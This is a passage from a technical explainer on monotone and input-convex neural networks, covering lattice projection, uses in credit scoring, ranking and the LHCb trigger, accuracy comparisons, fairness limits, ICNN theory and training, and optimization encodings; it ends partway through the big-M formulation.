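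For linear embeddings, projection sets negative weights to zero. For calibrators, a fast exact algorithm averages neighbouring values that are out of order. Lattices are harder to project because each value appears in several inequalities, and repairing one can break another. Seungil You and colleagues use an iterative method that stops once it has converged to within 10⁻⁷. Gupta and colleagues found a full projection after every step impractical. They instead follow each update until it reaches the boundary set by an inequality, then move along that boundary. Even so, training was generally at least ten times faster without the constraints.

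TensorFlow Lattice, Google's open-source library for these models, uses Dykstra's algorithm, which splits the inequalities into groups that are easy to satisfy and repeatedly projects onto each group in turn. According to TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_lib.project_by_dykstra*, the result is exact only after infinitely many rounds, and stopping earlier leaves small violations of monotonicity. A second function, TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_lib.finalize_constraints*, guarantees monotonicity by adjusting the values until every inequality holds, although the result may not be the nearest valid table. TensorFlow's source code for the lattice layer sets the defaults to ten rounds of projection and monotonicity at every training step.

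In PyTorch Lattice, a version for another machine-learning framework, the example training loop applies the constraints with a separate command after each step. Anyone who writes their own loop has to add this command themselves.

### Other shapes

The same method can enforce any rule that can be written as linear inequalities between the stored values. TensorFlow's overview of the library lists several such rules, including one that gives the function a single peak by making its values rise up to some vertex and fall after it. This requires at least three grid points.

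Pairwise trust makes the output more sensitive to one input when another is high. Suppose x₁ in the example table is a restaurant's average star rating and x₂ is its number of reviews. A rating based on many reviews deserves more trust, so it should have a larger effect. The table satisfies this rule because moving from the lowest to the highest rating adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 when there are many reviews and only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 when there are few.

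Pairwise dominance requires the slope in one input to be larger than the slope in another, so that the first input is more important to the model (TensorFlow, 2020). Neither input dominates in the example table, because the slope is larger in x₂ at (1, 0), where it is 0.5 against 0.3 in x₁, and larger in x₁ at (0, 1), where it is 0.6 against 0.2 in x₂. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) shows how to enforce dominance and other rules about several inputs in multi-layer lattice models too.

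A concave calibrator does not always give the whole model diminishing returns. A calibrator is concave if its slope never increases from one segment to the next, and it represents diminishing returns if it is also increasing. If the lattice has two grid points for that input and uses multilinear interpolation, its output changes linearly with the calibrated value, so a monotone model keeps the diminishing returns. With three grid points, the lattice's slope can increase at the middle one, and the diminishing returns can be lost. TensorFlow's *Flexible, controlled and interpretable ML with lattice based models* includes a code sample that combines a calibrator labelled "Diminishing returns" with three grid points, and the sample's settings do not rule out such an increase.

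These constraints also apply to one input at a time, which is weaker than convexity in all inputs together. The example table is linear, and therefore convex, in each input separately, but it is not convex in both together. It equals 0.3 at (0, 1) and 0.4 at (1, 0), so a convex function with those values could be at most 0.35 halfway between them, but the table's value there is 0.425.

### What an auditor can read off the model

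An auditor can check a single lattice for monotonicity by comparing neighbouring values, without searching for counterexamples or solving an optimization problem. Each value is the model's output for a specific combination of calibrated inputs, so an implausible one is easy to spot. If the lattice is monotone in all its inputs, its lowest and highest outputs are the values at the all-zeros and all-ones corners, here 0.1 and 0.9. After retraining, the auditor can compare the old and new tables to see where the model has changed.

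Developers can describe some of a model's behavior before they train it. *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2020) gives the example of a law-school model that uses grades (GPA) and admission test scores (LSAT). Before training, its developers can tell users that it "never penalizes higher GPA and higher LSAT scores".

Larger models are still guaranteed to be monotone, but they lose much of their transparency. One of Gupta and colleagues' lattices had 16 inputs, 15 of them monotone, and 65,536 values. A program can check its 491,520 inequalities, but no person will read the whole table. In an ensemble, each value is only one contribution to a sum. In a deep lattice network, the inputs to a middle layer are learned mixtures that may have no clear meaning.

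### The state of the TensorFlow Lattice library

The library still works but shows little sign of active development. Its latest release, version 2.1.1, dates from July 2024 and contains only bug fixes, according to TensorFlow's *Releases*. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded no commits or issue activity in the 90 days before 11 August 2025, though its owners had not archived the project. Anaconda's *tensorflow-lattice* page still listed 2.1.1 as the latest version in May 2026. Meanwhile, TensorFlow itself reached version 2.21 in March 2026 (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026, *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*).

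The library also depends on TF-Keras, an older version of TensorFlow's Keras interface for building neural networks. The Keras project describes TF-Keras as based on legacy code and Keras 3 as the main version. TensorFlow's tutorial on shape constraints ran with TF-Keras in March 2026, so existing models remain usable, but a team starting a new project would have to accept that dependency or use another implementation.

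## Where are guaranteed-monotone models used, and what accuracy do they give up?

Lending is the best-documented use of monotone models. A bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and the estimate affects who gets a loan, at what price, and how much capital the bank has to hold. A lender that refuses an application usually has to explain why. If it tells an applicant that her debts were too high, but the model isn't monotone in debt, paying some of it off could make her score worse, and the explanation would have misled her. A monotone model rules this out if her other inputs stay the same.

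Regulators ask for models that are sound and explainable, which is a broader requirement than monotonicity. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, cites the EU's data protection law, which obliges firms to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the international Basel rules on bank capital, which require banks to validate their models and explain them to supervisors. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance in 2011 calling for conceptually sound models. Tan describes monotone scores as a standard way to meet that expectation, and thinks a bank's validation team would reject a scorecard in which heavier use of credit lowered the estimated risk.

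Firms usually apply the constraint to a scorecard's features, which are summaries of the raw data, so the score may not be monotone in the raw data itself. Suppose a score worsens as the growth in a borrower's balance over six months increases. A borrower who owed 100 six months ago and owes 300 now has growth of 200. If he had owed 250 six months ago, the growth would be only 50 and his score would be better, even though he would have owed more. Tan therefore requires that a higher balance in any month never improve the score, but calls this stricter rule a normative commitment and "not a regulatory mandate".

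### What the constraint costs in credit scoring

Lenders can get a monotone score without a neural network. Simple scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending, according to Tan, but gradient-boosted trees with monotone constraints are increasingly common. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, and gives a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To make a tree monotone, the software rejects any test that would put the resulting numbers in the wrong order, and limits the numbers further down so that later tests can't undo that order. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so these models are also monotone by construction.

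Koklev measured the loss in accuracy by training such models with and without constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries and tuning both versions over the same settings. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how much AUC fell relative to the unconstrained model across the three libraries.

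| Dataset | Records | Constrained inputs | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% |

The monotone models lost almost no accuracy on the two largest datasets. On the German data, the test set had only 300 borrowers, and the confidence intervals for the loss included zero for all three libraries. The Polish data are the exception, and AUC understates the loss. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got about 13% worse. This would matter to a bank that uses those probabilities to set prices, even if the ranking of borrowers hardly changed.

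Koklev concludes that constraining many inputs reduces accuracy most on smaller datasets. That may be right, but only the Polish data support it, because the German dataset, though smaller, had few constraints. The confidence intervals also come from resampling the test cases of a single train-test split, so they don't show how much the accuracy loss would vary with a different split.

### Ranking products and search results

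Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, which is what monotonicity constrains. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which should favour a product with more reviews over an otherwise identical one. If the score is monotone in the number of reviews and the average rating, a product that is at least as good as another on both, and otherwise identical, never scores lower.

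Google developed lattice models partly for problems such as matching advertisements to search queries. Tan notes that lattice models have since run in production ranking systems, but gives no figures for how monotonicity affected their accuracy.

### Choosing which particle collisions to keep

LHCb, one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, uses a monotone network to decide which collisions to record. Protons collide there 40 million times a second, which produces far more data than anyone can store, so a system called the trigger has to select collisions immediately. The network helps the trigger find particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before decaying into others with high momentum.

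The physicists wanted a score that rises with both the distance travelled and the momentum. In a simplified version with two inputs, Kitouni and colleagues show that an ordinary network learned to reject the most distant decays. This fit its training data, since few of the particles live long enough to get that far, and other particles hitting the detector's material often produce false signals at large distances. But physicists are especially interested in the longest-lived particles. Some proposed explanations of dark matter also predict new particles that would live longer still, and no training set can include examples of a particle nobody has seen.

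Boosted trees with monotone constraints also fixed this problem, but their output changes in steps. This can cause sudden jumps in the share of particles selected, which are hard to correct for in later analysis. Kitouni and colleagues' network, which has only four inputs and three layers, gives a smooth output, limits the effect of small measurement errors, and runs four times faster than the trees it replaced. LHCb adopted it as its main trigger selection for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022.

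In the two-input version, the monotone models selected a few percent fewer of the wanted particles overall. About 1,000 training runs of the full network with different random seeds differed by about 0.1%, so a loss of a few percent is probably not noise. But the physicists measured this loss on simulated data with few very long-lived particles, and they imposed the constraint to keep the network from optimizing for that mix. For the full network, Kitouni and colleagues compared 41 types of decay and describe the loss as small.

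### How monotone networks compare with each other

Most papers on monotone networks compare them with other monotone models. Deep lattice networks set the standard in 2017. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) describes them as better than the earlier methods, but expensive when there are many inputs. Later papers have mostly tested on the same few public datasets:

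- COMPAS, with records of 6,172 people, where the task is to predict reoffending within two years;
- a loan dataset in which, for example, the predicted risk must not fall with past bankruptcies or rise with income;
- a set of 54,270 blog posts, where the task is to predict the number of comments and only 8 of 276 inputs are monotone;
- a heart-disease dataset with 13 inputs, two of them monotone.

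The next table gives results collected by Sartor and colleagues. The blog column shows root mean squared error, where lower is better, and the other columns show test accuracy. The ± figures appear to be the spread over repeated runs.

| Model | COMPAS | Loans | Blog posts | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone boosted trees | 68.5 ± 0.1% | 63.7 ± 0.1% | 0.176 ± 0.005 | – |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 75 ± 4% |
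| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 86 ± 2% |
| Network verified after training | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.159 ± 0.001 | – |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 89 ± 1% |
| Non-negative weights with mixed activations | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 89 ± 0% |
| Added slope, Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 90 ± 2% |
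| Switching activations, Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 94 ± 1% |

The newer designs beat deep lattice networks on COMPAS by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the run-to-run variation. They are nearly tied with each other, as the last four rows differ by at most 0.3 points on COMPAS and 0.2 on loans. If the COMPAS test set is a fifth of the data, 0.2 points is two or three people. The gaps are clearer on the blog data, where the best error is about 7% lower than the deep lattice network's, and on heart disease, where the spreads are also larger.

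These datasets may be so easy that adequate designs score about as well as good ones. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy on COMPAS with a network of 37 parameters, while the verified network had 23,112. On the blog data, they reduced their error from 0.160 to 0.155 by using only the most important inputs, which also cut the number of parameters from 2,225 to 177. That improvement is as large as many of the differences between architectures.

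Every model in the table is monotone, so the table can't show how much accuracy a model loses by being monotone. For that we need comparisons like Koklev's or the one at LHCb.

### Is the unconstrained model the right comparison?

Tan argues that even in those comparisons, researchers often ask the wrong question. Lenders typically reduce a borrower's history to features such as the average balance over six months, the highest balance, or the number of months above some limit. None of these can fall when one month's balance rises. If the lender feeds them into boosted trees with monotone constraints, the whole system is monotone in every month's balance. The lender should then ask what a monotone neural network would add to a system that already has the guarantee.

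The lender has still given up whatever accuracy boosted trees lose under the constraints, and under Tan's strict rule it must also leave out features like balance growth, which Tan accepts can be useful for prediction. But this is true with either model. For a lender whose current model is unconstrained, Koklev's comparison remains the relevant one.

In Tan's experiments with lenders' features, every model is provably monotone. What differs is whether the model learns how to summarize the history or an analyst decides this in advance. The learned model reads the balances x₁, x₂, … in order and keeps two running numbers:

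eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

The first number is a sum in which older months count for less, and the second records the worst month so far. Training fits the monotone functions g₁ and g₂ and the decay α, which lies between 0 and 1. A final monotone function turns the two numbers into a score.

All the data are synthetic. Tan wrote 15 rules for how risk depends on a history of 24 periods, which we can think of as months. For each rule, a program generated 50,000 histories for training and 10,000 for testing, with about a quarter of borrowers defaulting. Tan repeated the experiments with five random seeds. Because the true rule is known, we can calculate the best AUC any model could reach, but real borrowers may not follow rules like these.

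The monotone model lost at most 0.0017 AUC compared with ordinary recurrent networks on the five rules closest to its own design. In a related experiment, the ordinary networks' outputs moved in the wrong direction in about 40% of the monotonicity tests, and training with a penalty reduced this only to about 35%.

Tan trained the model's first running number to imitate common hand-made features and measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put all borrowers in the same order. The correlation was at least 0.996 for features that add up a separate contribution from each month, such as the total balance or the number of months above a limit. It was about 0.95 to 0.97 for averages over a recent window, 0.924 for the longest unbroken run of months above a limit, and 0.628 for a weighted sum covering only the early months.

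The two worst of these failures differ in size but have a similar cause, which we can see in a three-month history. The history "high, high, low" has a longer run of high balances than "high, low, high". But in the weighted sum, the final month has a weight of 1 and the month before it has a weight of α, which is less than 1, so "high, low, high" gets at least as high a value, whatever g₁ and α are. Similarly, a high balance in the last month always counts at least as much as the same balance in the first month, so the sum can't single out the early months.

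This is a practical problem because lenders define delinquency by consecutive missed payments. Adding a counter for the longest run solves it, and the counter is monotone because raising a balance can't shorten a run. On the rule based on runs, the counter raised AUC from 0.806 to 0.833, the highest possible value. A similar feature for early months raised AUC from 0.689 to 0.761 on the early-months rule, also the maximum. But boosted trees given all 24 monthly balances reached 0.760 on that rule without a special feature.

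The learned model's largest gain over hand-made features was 0.019 AUC. This came when the true risk depended almost entirely on the latest month (a decay of 0.1) and the hand-made features included weighted sums with decays of 0.5 and above. Another set of features, modelled on what credit bureaus sell, included the latest balance and trailed the learned model by only 0.0004. When boosted trees received both sets, the learned model's advantage was at most 0.004 at every decay tested. Tan notes that lenders often treat a difference of 0.01 as material, so the advantage over a careful analyst is smaller than that threshold.

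With 1,000 training histories, the learned model beat trees trained on raw monthly balances by about 0.018 AUC on one rule, but roughly tied with trees trained on hand-made features. In a stress test that multiplied all balances by eight, the trees using hand-made features fell to between 0.784 and 0.790, because a tree's output is constant beyond the range of its training data. The learned model scored 0.815, and the best result, 0.848, came from a monotone network using hand-made features. So a lender with good features and plenty of data would gain little from learning the summary, at least on these rules, though one that doesn't know which features it needs might gain more.

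### When several inputs change at once

Although monotonicity is defined by changing one input at a time, it also covers several changes if all of them are improvements, because we can make them one after another:

f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) ≤ f(a′, b′).

A monotonicity guarantee doesn't cover cases where one input improves and another gets worse, or where an unrestricted input changes too. Many real decisions have such mixed effects. A borrower who pays off a loan and closes the account has less debt, but may also end up with a shorter credit history, so her score could fall even though the model is monotone in both. The claim that an improvement never lowers the score is therefore true of the model's inputs, but not always of people's actions.

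Pairwise dominance, one of the lattice constraints described earlier, addresses part of this objection. If one input dominates another, raising the first by one unit while lowering the second by one unit never lowers the output. For example, if recent missed payments dominate older ones in a model that predicts risk, moving a missed payment from two years ago to last month never reduces the predicted risk. Ordinary monotonicity allows such a reduction because it doesn't constrain the effect of one input relative to the other.

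Extra constraints also exclude more functions. Tan's model without the added counters has a similar rule built in: a high balance counts at least as much in a later month as in an earlier one, so the model can't represent a risk that depends on the early months. Dominance also needs inputs in comparable units, and someone has to justify each pair of inputs, of which there are 45 with ten inputs.

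### When the direction is wrong

The architecture enforces the constraint just as strictly when the developer chooses the wrong direction. Suppose the risk of default rises steadily with some input, but the developer has constrained the prediction never to rise with it. If this is the only input, the best fit by squared error is a constant, which ignores the input but still passes a test for monotonicity.

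Relationships that change direction may be more common. For example, both very low and very high blood pressure can be dangerous. Suppose the true risk is |x|, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best non-decreasing fit is flat at about 0.41 until x reaches 0.41, and then follows the true line. At x = −1 the model predicts 0.41, although the true risk is 1. Koklev suspects a conflict between the constraints and the real relationships in the Polish bankruptcy data, where 41 financial ratios had a required direction.

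As a precaution, Koklev based the direction of each constraint on economic reasoning and earlier research, checked it against the training data, and left unclear cases unconstrained. That is sensible for credit, but sometimes a constraint should go against the training data. At LHCb, the training data favoured rejecting the most distant decays, and the physicists had good reasons to override that pattern. If a relationship is known to change direction, the developer can use a constraint that allows a single peak or valley, or replace an input such as blood pressure with its distance from a healthy range.

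### Monotonicity and fairness

Nolte and colleagues mention fairness as one reason to want monotone models. Monotone models provide fairness in a narrow sense, between two people who differ only in a constrained input. But Tan warns that this doesn't limit how much error rates differ between groups, or ensure that a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to the same actual risk in each group.

A monotone model can also pass on bias in its inputs. Suppose the police record offences by one group twice as often as the same behaviour by another. A model whose risk score can never fall as recorded offences rise will usually rate the first group as riskier, and the extra records can never lower anyone's score. Nolte and colleagues note that journalists found COMPAS, a commercial risk score, to be racially biased. The COMPAS results in the table above measure only how often the models' predictions are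 correct, so they can't show whether monotone models trained on these records are also biased.

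## What makes a neural network convex in its inputs?

ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex. This limits which monotone functions they can represent, but it helps an engineer find the input with the lowest predicted cost. However, these networks are also monotone, and a cost is often lowest in the middle of an input's range. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) introduced the input-convex neural network (ICNN), which is convex but need not be monotone.

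### The layers and the proof

An ICNN with input x computes its hidden layers z₁, z₂, …, z_L and its output f as follows:

z₁ = g(S₀x + b₀)

zₖ₊₁ = g(Wₖzₖ + Sₖx + bₖ)

f(x) = c · z_L + a · x + β.

The weights between hidden layers (the matrices Wₖ) and the output weights c must be non-negative. The activation g must be convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. The matrices Sₖ and the vector a, which connect the input directly to every layer, can have entries of any sign, as can the biases.

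Two facts prove that f is convex. One is that a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. To see this, multiply each function's convexity inequality by its weight and add the results. A negative weight would reverse its inequality. The other is the composition rule from the first section: g(h(x)) is convex if h is convex and g is convex and non-decreasing. For any inputs x and y and any α between 0 and 1,

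g(h(αx + (1 − α)y)) ≤ g(αh(x) + (1 − α)h(y)) ≤ αg(h(x)) + (1 − α)g(h(y)).

The left inequality holds because h is convex and g never decreases, and the right one because g is convex.

In the first layer, S₀x + b₀ is affine and therefore convex, so every entry of z₁ is a convex function of x. If every entry of zₖ is convex, so is every entry of Wₖzₖ, because the weights in Wₖ are non-negative. Adding the affine term Sₖx + bₖ and applying g both preserve convexity, so every entry of zₖ₊₁ is convex. The same argument shows that the output is convex.

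*Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that the first activation can be any convex function, even a decreasing one, because a convex function of an affine function is always convex. The first layer could, for example, square its values.

Although the network is convex in its inputs, the training loss is not convex in the weights, so training can end in a poor local minimum.

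### Why the input connects to every layer

Hidden layers in an ordinary network can pass an input along unchanged, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The subtraction requires a negative weight on a hidden value, which isn't allowed in an ICNN, so Amos and colleagues connect the input directly to each layer.

These connections let the network compute the largest of several affine functions. For two functions p and q,

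max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q).

To find the largest of three affine functions p, q and r, the network can compute z₁ = ReLU(p − q), then z₂ = ReLU(z₁ + q − r), and finally z₂ + r. The weights on z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and the direct connections supply q − r and r, which can slope in any direction. Finding the largest of K affine functions this way takes K − 1 ReLUs, one per layer. Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018) use a similar construction in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* to prove that ICNNs can approximate any convex function of bounded slope on a bounded region.

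The direct connections matter less if the inputs have known limits, because neurons can then carry x and −x forward. For example, when x is between −10 and 10, ReLU(x + 10) equals x + 10 and ReLU(10 − x) equals 10 − x, and later biases can cancel the 10s. This takes up to two neurons per input in every layer.

Chen and colleagues also use a variant in which all weights are non-negative, including those on the direct connections. The network receives both x and −x as inputs to make up for the lack of negative weights. One network's output can then feed into another without breaking convexity, which helps when predicting several time steps ahead. They note that doubling the number of inputs may make training harder.

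### Convexity in only some inputs

Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use from the thermostat setting x and the outdoor temperature u. The operator can choose x but not u, so the model only needs to be convex in x for each fixed u.

In Amos and colleagues' partially convex network, an ordinary network processes u and produces three lists of numbers, p, q and r, for each layer of the convex part:

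zₖ₊₁ = g(Wₖ(zₖ ∘ p) + Sₖ(x ∘ q) + r),

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A ReLU keeps p non-negative, while q and r can have any sign. For a fixed u, all three are constants and the formula is an ordinary ICNN layer in x. The unrestricted input can still reshape the function freely. For example,

ReLU(x − s(u)) + ReLU(s(u) − x) = |x − s(u)|

is convex in x for any network s, so the best thermostat setting can depend on the outdoor temperature in any way.

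Amos and colleagues tested such a network on completing photographs of faces. The left half of the face was the unrestricted input, and the prediction was the right half that minimized the network's output. With the same minimization method, the mean squared error was 872 with the convexity constraint and 851 without it. A better method lowered the constrained network's error to 833, so the constraint did little harm to accuracy in this test.

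*Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026), on scheduling power stations, uses a simpler design. A separate step condenses the possible future conditions into a list of numbers, which enter the ICNN's first layer together with the decision. The predicted cost is convex in the decision for any fixed conditions.

### Evaluating and minimizing the network as a linear program

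A linear program minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve it to the global minimum. Take the small ICNN

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1),

which is 0 between −1 and 1 and rises with a slope of 1 on either side. Replace each ReLU with a new variable and two inequalities:

minimize s + t subject to s ≥ x − 1, s ≥ 0, t ≥ −x − 1 and t ≥ 0.

At x = 3, these inequalities require s ≥ 2 and t ≥ 0, so the minimum is 2, which equals f(3). They allow a larger s, but minimizing makes s equal to the larger of x − 1 and 0, which is ReLU(x − 1). If x is also a variable, the same program minimizes f, and any x from −1 to 1 gives the minimum of 0.

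For a deeper ICNN, the program minimizes f subject to zₖ₊₁ ≥ Wₖzₖ + Sₖx + bₖ and zₖ₊₁ ≥ 0 in every layer. This works because the weights on hidden values are non-negative, so making a hidden value larger than necessary cannot lower the output. With a minus sign between the two ReLUs in the example, the program would minimize s − t, and t could grow without limit. An ordinary ReLU network therefore needs a binary variable for each neuron, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Even for an ICNN, the linear form can fail inside a larger optimization problem if overstating the network's output leads to a better solution.

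Amos and colleagues consider the linear program impractical for large networks, because it has a variable for every neuron and the usual solvers don't take advantage of the hardware that makes neural networks fast. They use approximate methods instead, including one based on tangents. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the tangents at a few points give a lower bound on the minimum, which limits how much further the search could improve. They usually stopped after five rounds.

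Turan, Mdoe and Jäschke (2023), in *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control*, warn that a controller minimizing a function with a flat bottom, like f, has no unique best action and may perform poorly near its target. They add a fixed bowl-shaped quadratic to the ICNN, which makes the minimum unique.

### Keeping the weights non-negative during training

The methods for keeping these weights nonnegative are the same as for monotone networks. Amos and colleagues clip negative weights to zero, while others compute the weights from unrestricted parameters, often with the softplus function, w = ln(1 + eᵛ).

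Clipping and softplus both have trouble with weights near zero, as Siahkoohi explains in *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (2026). A clipped weight receives its full gradient and can leave zero easily, but it keeps returning because the training batches are random. With softplus, the gradient shrinks along with the weight. Once v is below about −2.9, a weight of about 0.05, less than a twentieth of the gradient reaches v and the weight hardly moves.

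Siahkoohi's remedy, the lift, adds the output of a second network to v. That network takes the current training batch as input, so v varies from batch to batch, which can help a stuck weight escape. After training, the second network's output is fixed, leaving an ordinary ICNN. The lift fitted the target better than softplus in all 120 paired runs on one-dimensional probability distributions, and it clearly beat clipping on three of the four distributions. On an image reconstruction task, it reached its best result about three times sooner than softplus. On a problem where no softplus weights got stuck, all three methods performed equally well.

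### Starting values

Ordinary networks start with random weights that average zero, so positive and negative contributions roughly cancel and the signal stays about the same size from layer to layer. Non-negative weights can't average zero unless they are all zero. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons and the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.14, a common choice for ReLU networks of this width. Clipping the negative weights to zero leaves an average weight of about 0.056. Each neuron then takes a weighted sum of 100 non-negative inputs, so the typical value grows about 5.6-fold per layer and more than 5,000-fold over five layers. The neurons in a layer also become strongly correlated, because they all sum the same inputs with non-negative weights.

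In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) calculate starting values that avoid this. Negative biases cancel the average growth, and the mean and spread of the weights keep the correlation between neurons at ½. Non-negative weights make a correlation of zero impossible, and at a correlation of 1 all neurons would do the same thing. For a layer with 100 inputs, their formulas give weights with a mean of about 0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and biases of about −0.73. They draw the weights from a log-normal distribution, so most are tiny and a few are much larger.

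On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, ICNNs with standard starting values could not reduce the training loss as far as an ordinary network, but ICNNs with the new starting values learned about as well. Across 12 toxicity tests for drug molecules, the new values raised the overall AUC from 78.3% to 80.6%. These networks had no direct connections after the first layer, so Hoedt and Klambauer doubt that ICNNs need them. *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems* (2025) uses the same starting values because ordinary ICNNs converged poorly.

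The new starting values don't suit every training method. Hoedt and Klambauer tested them with clipping. When Siahkoohi used them on the image reconstruction task, the network trained with clipping but did not train at all with softplus within the usual number of steps. This is probably because the formulas make most weights very small. In a layer with 100 inputs, about 93% of the weights would start below 0.05, where softplus passes on almost no gradient.

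### Checking whether the data suit the constraint

An ICNN can't fit a relationship that is far from convex. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, suggest a quick test that trains three small networks on the same data: an ordinary network, an ICNN, and an ICNN with the sign of the target flipped. If the first ICNN is nearly as accurate as the ordinary network on held-out data, the relationship is roughly convex. If the second is, the relationship is roughly concave, and its negative is a suitable target. A larger ICNN trained on the better target can then serve as the final model.

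The result depends on the range of the data. The capped loan curve c(x) = min(1, max(0, x)) is concave between 0 and 2, so the flipped ICNN can fit −c exactly there, as ReLU(1 − x) − 1. Between −1 and 2 the curve is neither convex nor concave, and both ICNNs have a maximum error of at least 0.25. A large gap can also come from poor training, so it is worth trying better starting values before giving up on convexity.

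Theory sometimes shows whether the target function is convex. In the power-station problem, the true cost is convex in the first decision if all later decisions are continuous, but generally not if some of them are yes-or-no choices. When the target is convex, the constraint can help. Turan and colleagues found that an ICNN needed much less training data than an ordinary network, because the constraint rules out many functions that would overfit.

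If neither ICNN fits, one option is to subtract one ICNN from another, which *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes as a way to model non-convex functions. The loan curve, for example, is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Such a difference may not be convex, so a search for its minimum can end at a point that isn't the lowest. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) adapts ICNNs to functions that are closer to convex, such as those that become convex when a quadratic is added.

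### Other convex models

The simplest alternative is to learn the affine functions directly and output the largest of them:

f(x) = max(a₁ · x + b₁, …, a_K · x + b_K).

A maximum of affine functions is convex for any values of the parameters. It can approximate every convex function on a bounded region, but *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (2026) notes that it may need a large number of parameters. An ICNN can be far smaller. The sum ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₂₀) uses 20 ReLUs, but each can be on or off independently, so writing the sum as a maximum takes 2²⁰ affine functions, over a million. Networks with one hidden layer lose this advantage when there is only a single input, because 20 ReLUs then produce at most 21 affine pieces.

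In *Log-sum-exp neural networks and posynomial models for convex and log-log-convex data*, Calafiore, Gaubert and Possieri (2018) smooth this maximum with LSE, the same formula Igel uses in monotone networks. Igel's weights must be positive to make the output monotone, but the formula gives a convex function for weights of any sign. Calafiore and colleagues used such networks to model the vibration of a vehicle's suspension and the power released by burning propane, then optimized the designs. The same network applied to logarithms can fit some functions that aren't convex, such as x₁x₂ for positive inputs.

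Ordinary ReLU networks can also be convex without following the ICNN rules. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that with one hidden layer this offers no advantage, because an ICNN of the same width can compute any convex function that such a network can. With two hidden layers it does. Writing r₁ = ReLU(x₁) and r₂ = ReLU(x₂), their example is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−r₁ + r₂ − 1) + ReLU(2r₁ + r₂ − 0.5).

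The weight of −1 on r₁ breaks the ICNN rule, but f is still convex. Whenever the first outer ReLU is active, r₂ is greater than 1, so the second is active too, and its weight of 2 outweighs the −1. Gagneux and colleagues prove that no ICNN with two hidden layers of two neurons can compute this function. A deeper ICNN can, because f is the maximum of six affine functions, which the construction described earlier computes with five ReLUs in five layers.

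This extra freedom is hard to exploit in training, because whether a negative weight is harmless depends on which neurons can be active together. Gagneux and colleagues instead provide a numerical check for small trained networks. A ReLU network is convex if its graph bends upwards wherever two of its linear pieces meet, and one test per boundary is enough.

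## What does convexity gain when a network is used in optimization and control?

Engineers often train a network as a surrogate, a stand-in for a function that is unknown or slow to compute, and then search for the inputs that give the best result. Relief planners, for example, want the cheapest basket of food that people will still find palatable. They can write prices and nutrients as linear formulas, but they have to learn palatability from data. Their problem has the form

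minimize h(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0 and y = f(x),

where x lists the decisions (the grams of each food), f is the trained network and y is its output. The functions h and g describe the cost and the other requirements. The equation y = f(x) is the hard part. For an ordinary ReLU network it usually leads to a mixed-integer program, while for an ICNN a few linear inequalities can often replace it.

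### One yes-or-no variable per ReLU

Suppose the number a that enters a ReLU always lies between a negative limit L and a positive limit U. The standard encoding, called the big-M formulation, describes the ReLU's output z with an extra variable s and a binary variable δ:

z − s = a, 0 ≤ z ≤ Uδ, 0 ≤ s ≤ −L(1 − δ), δ = 0 or 1.

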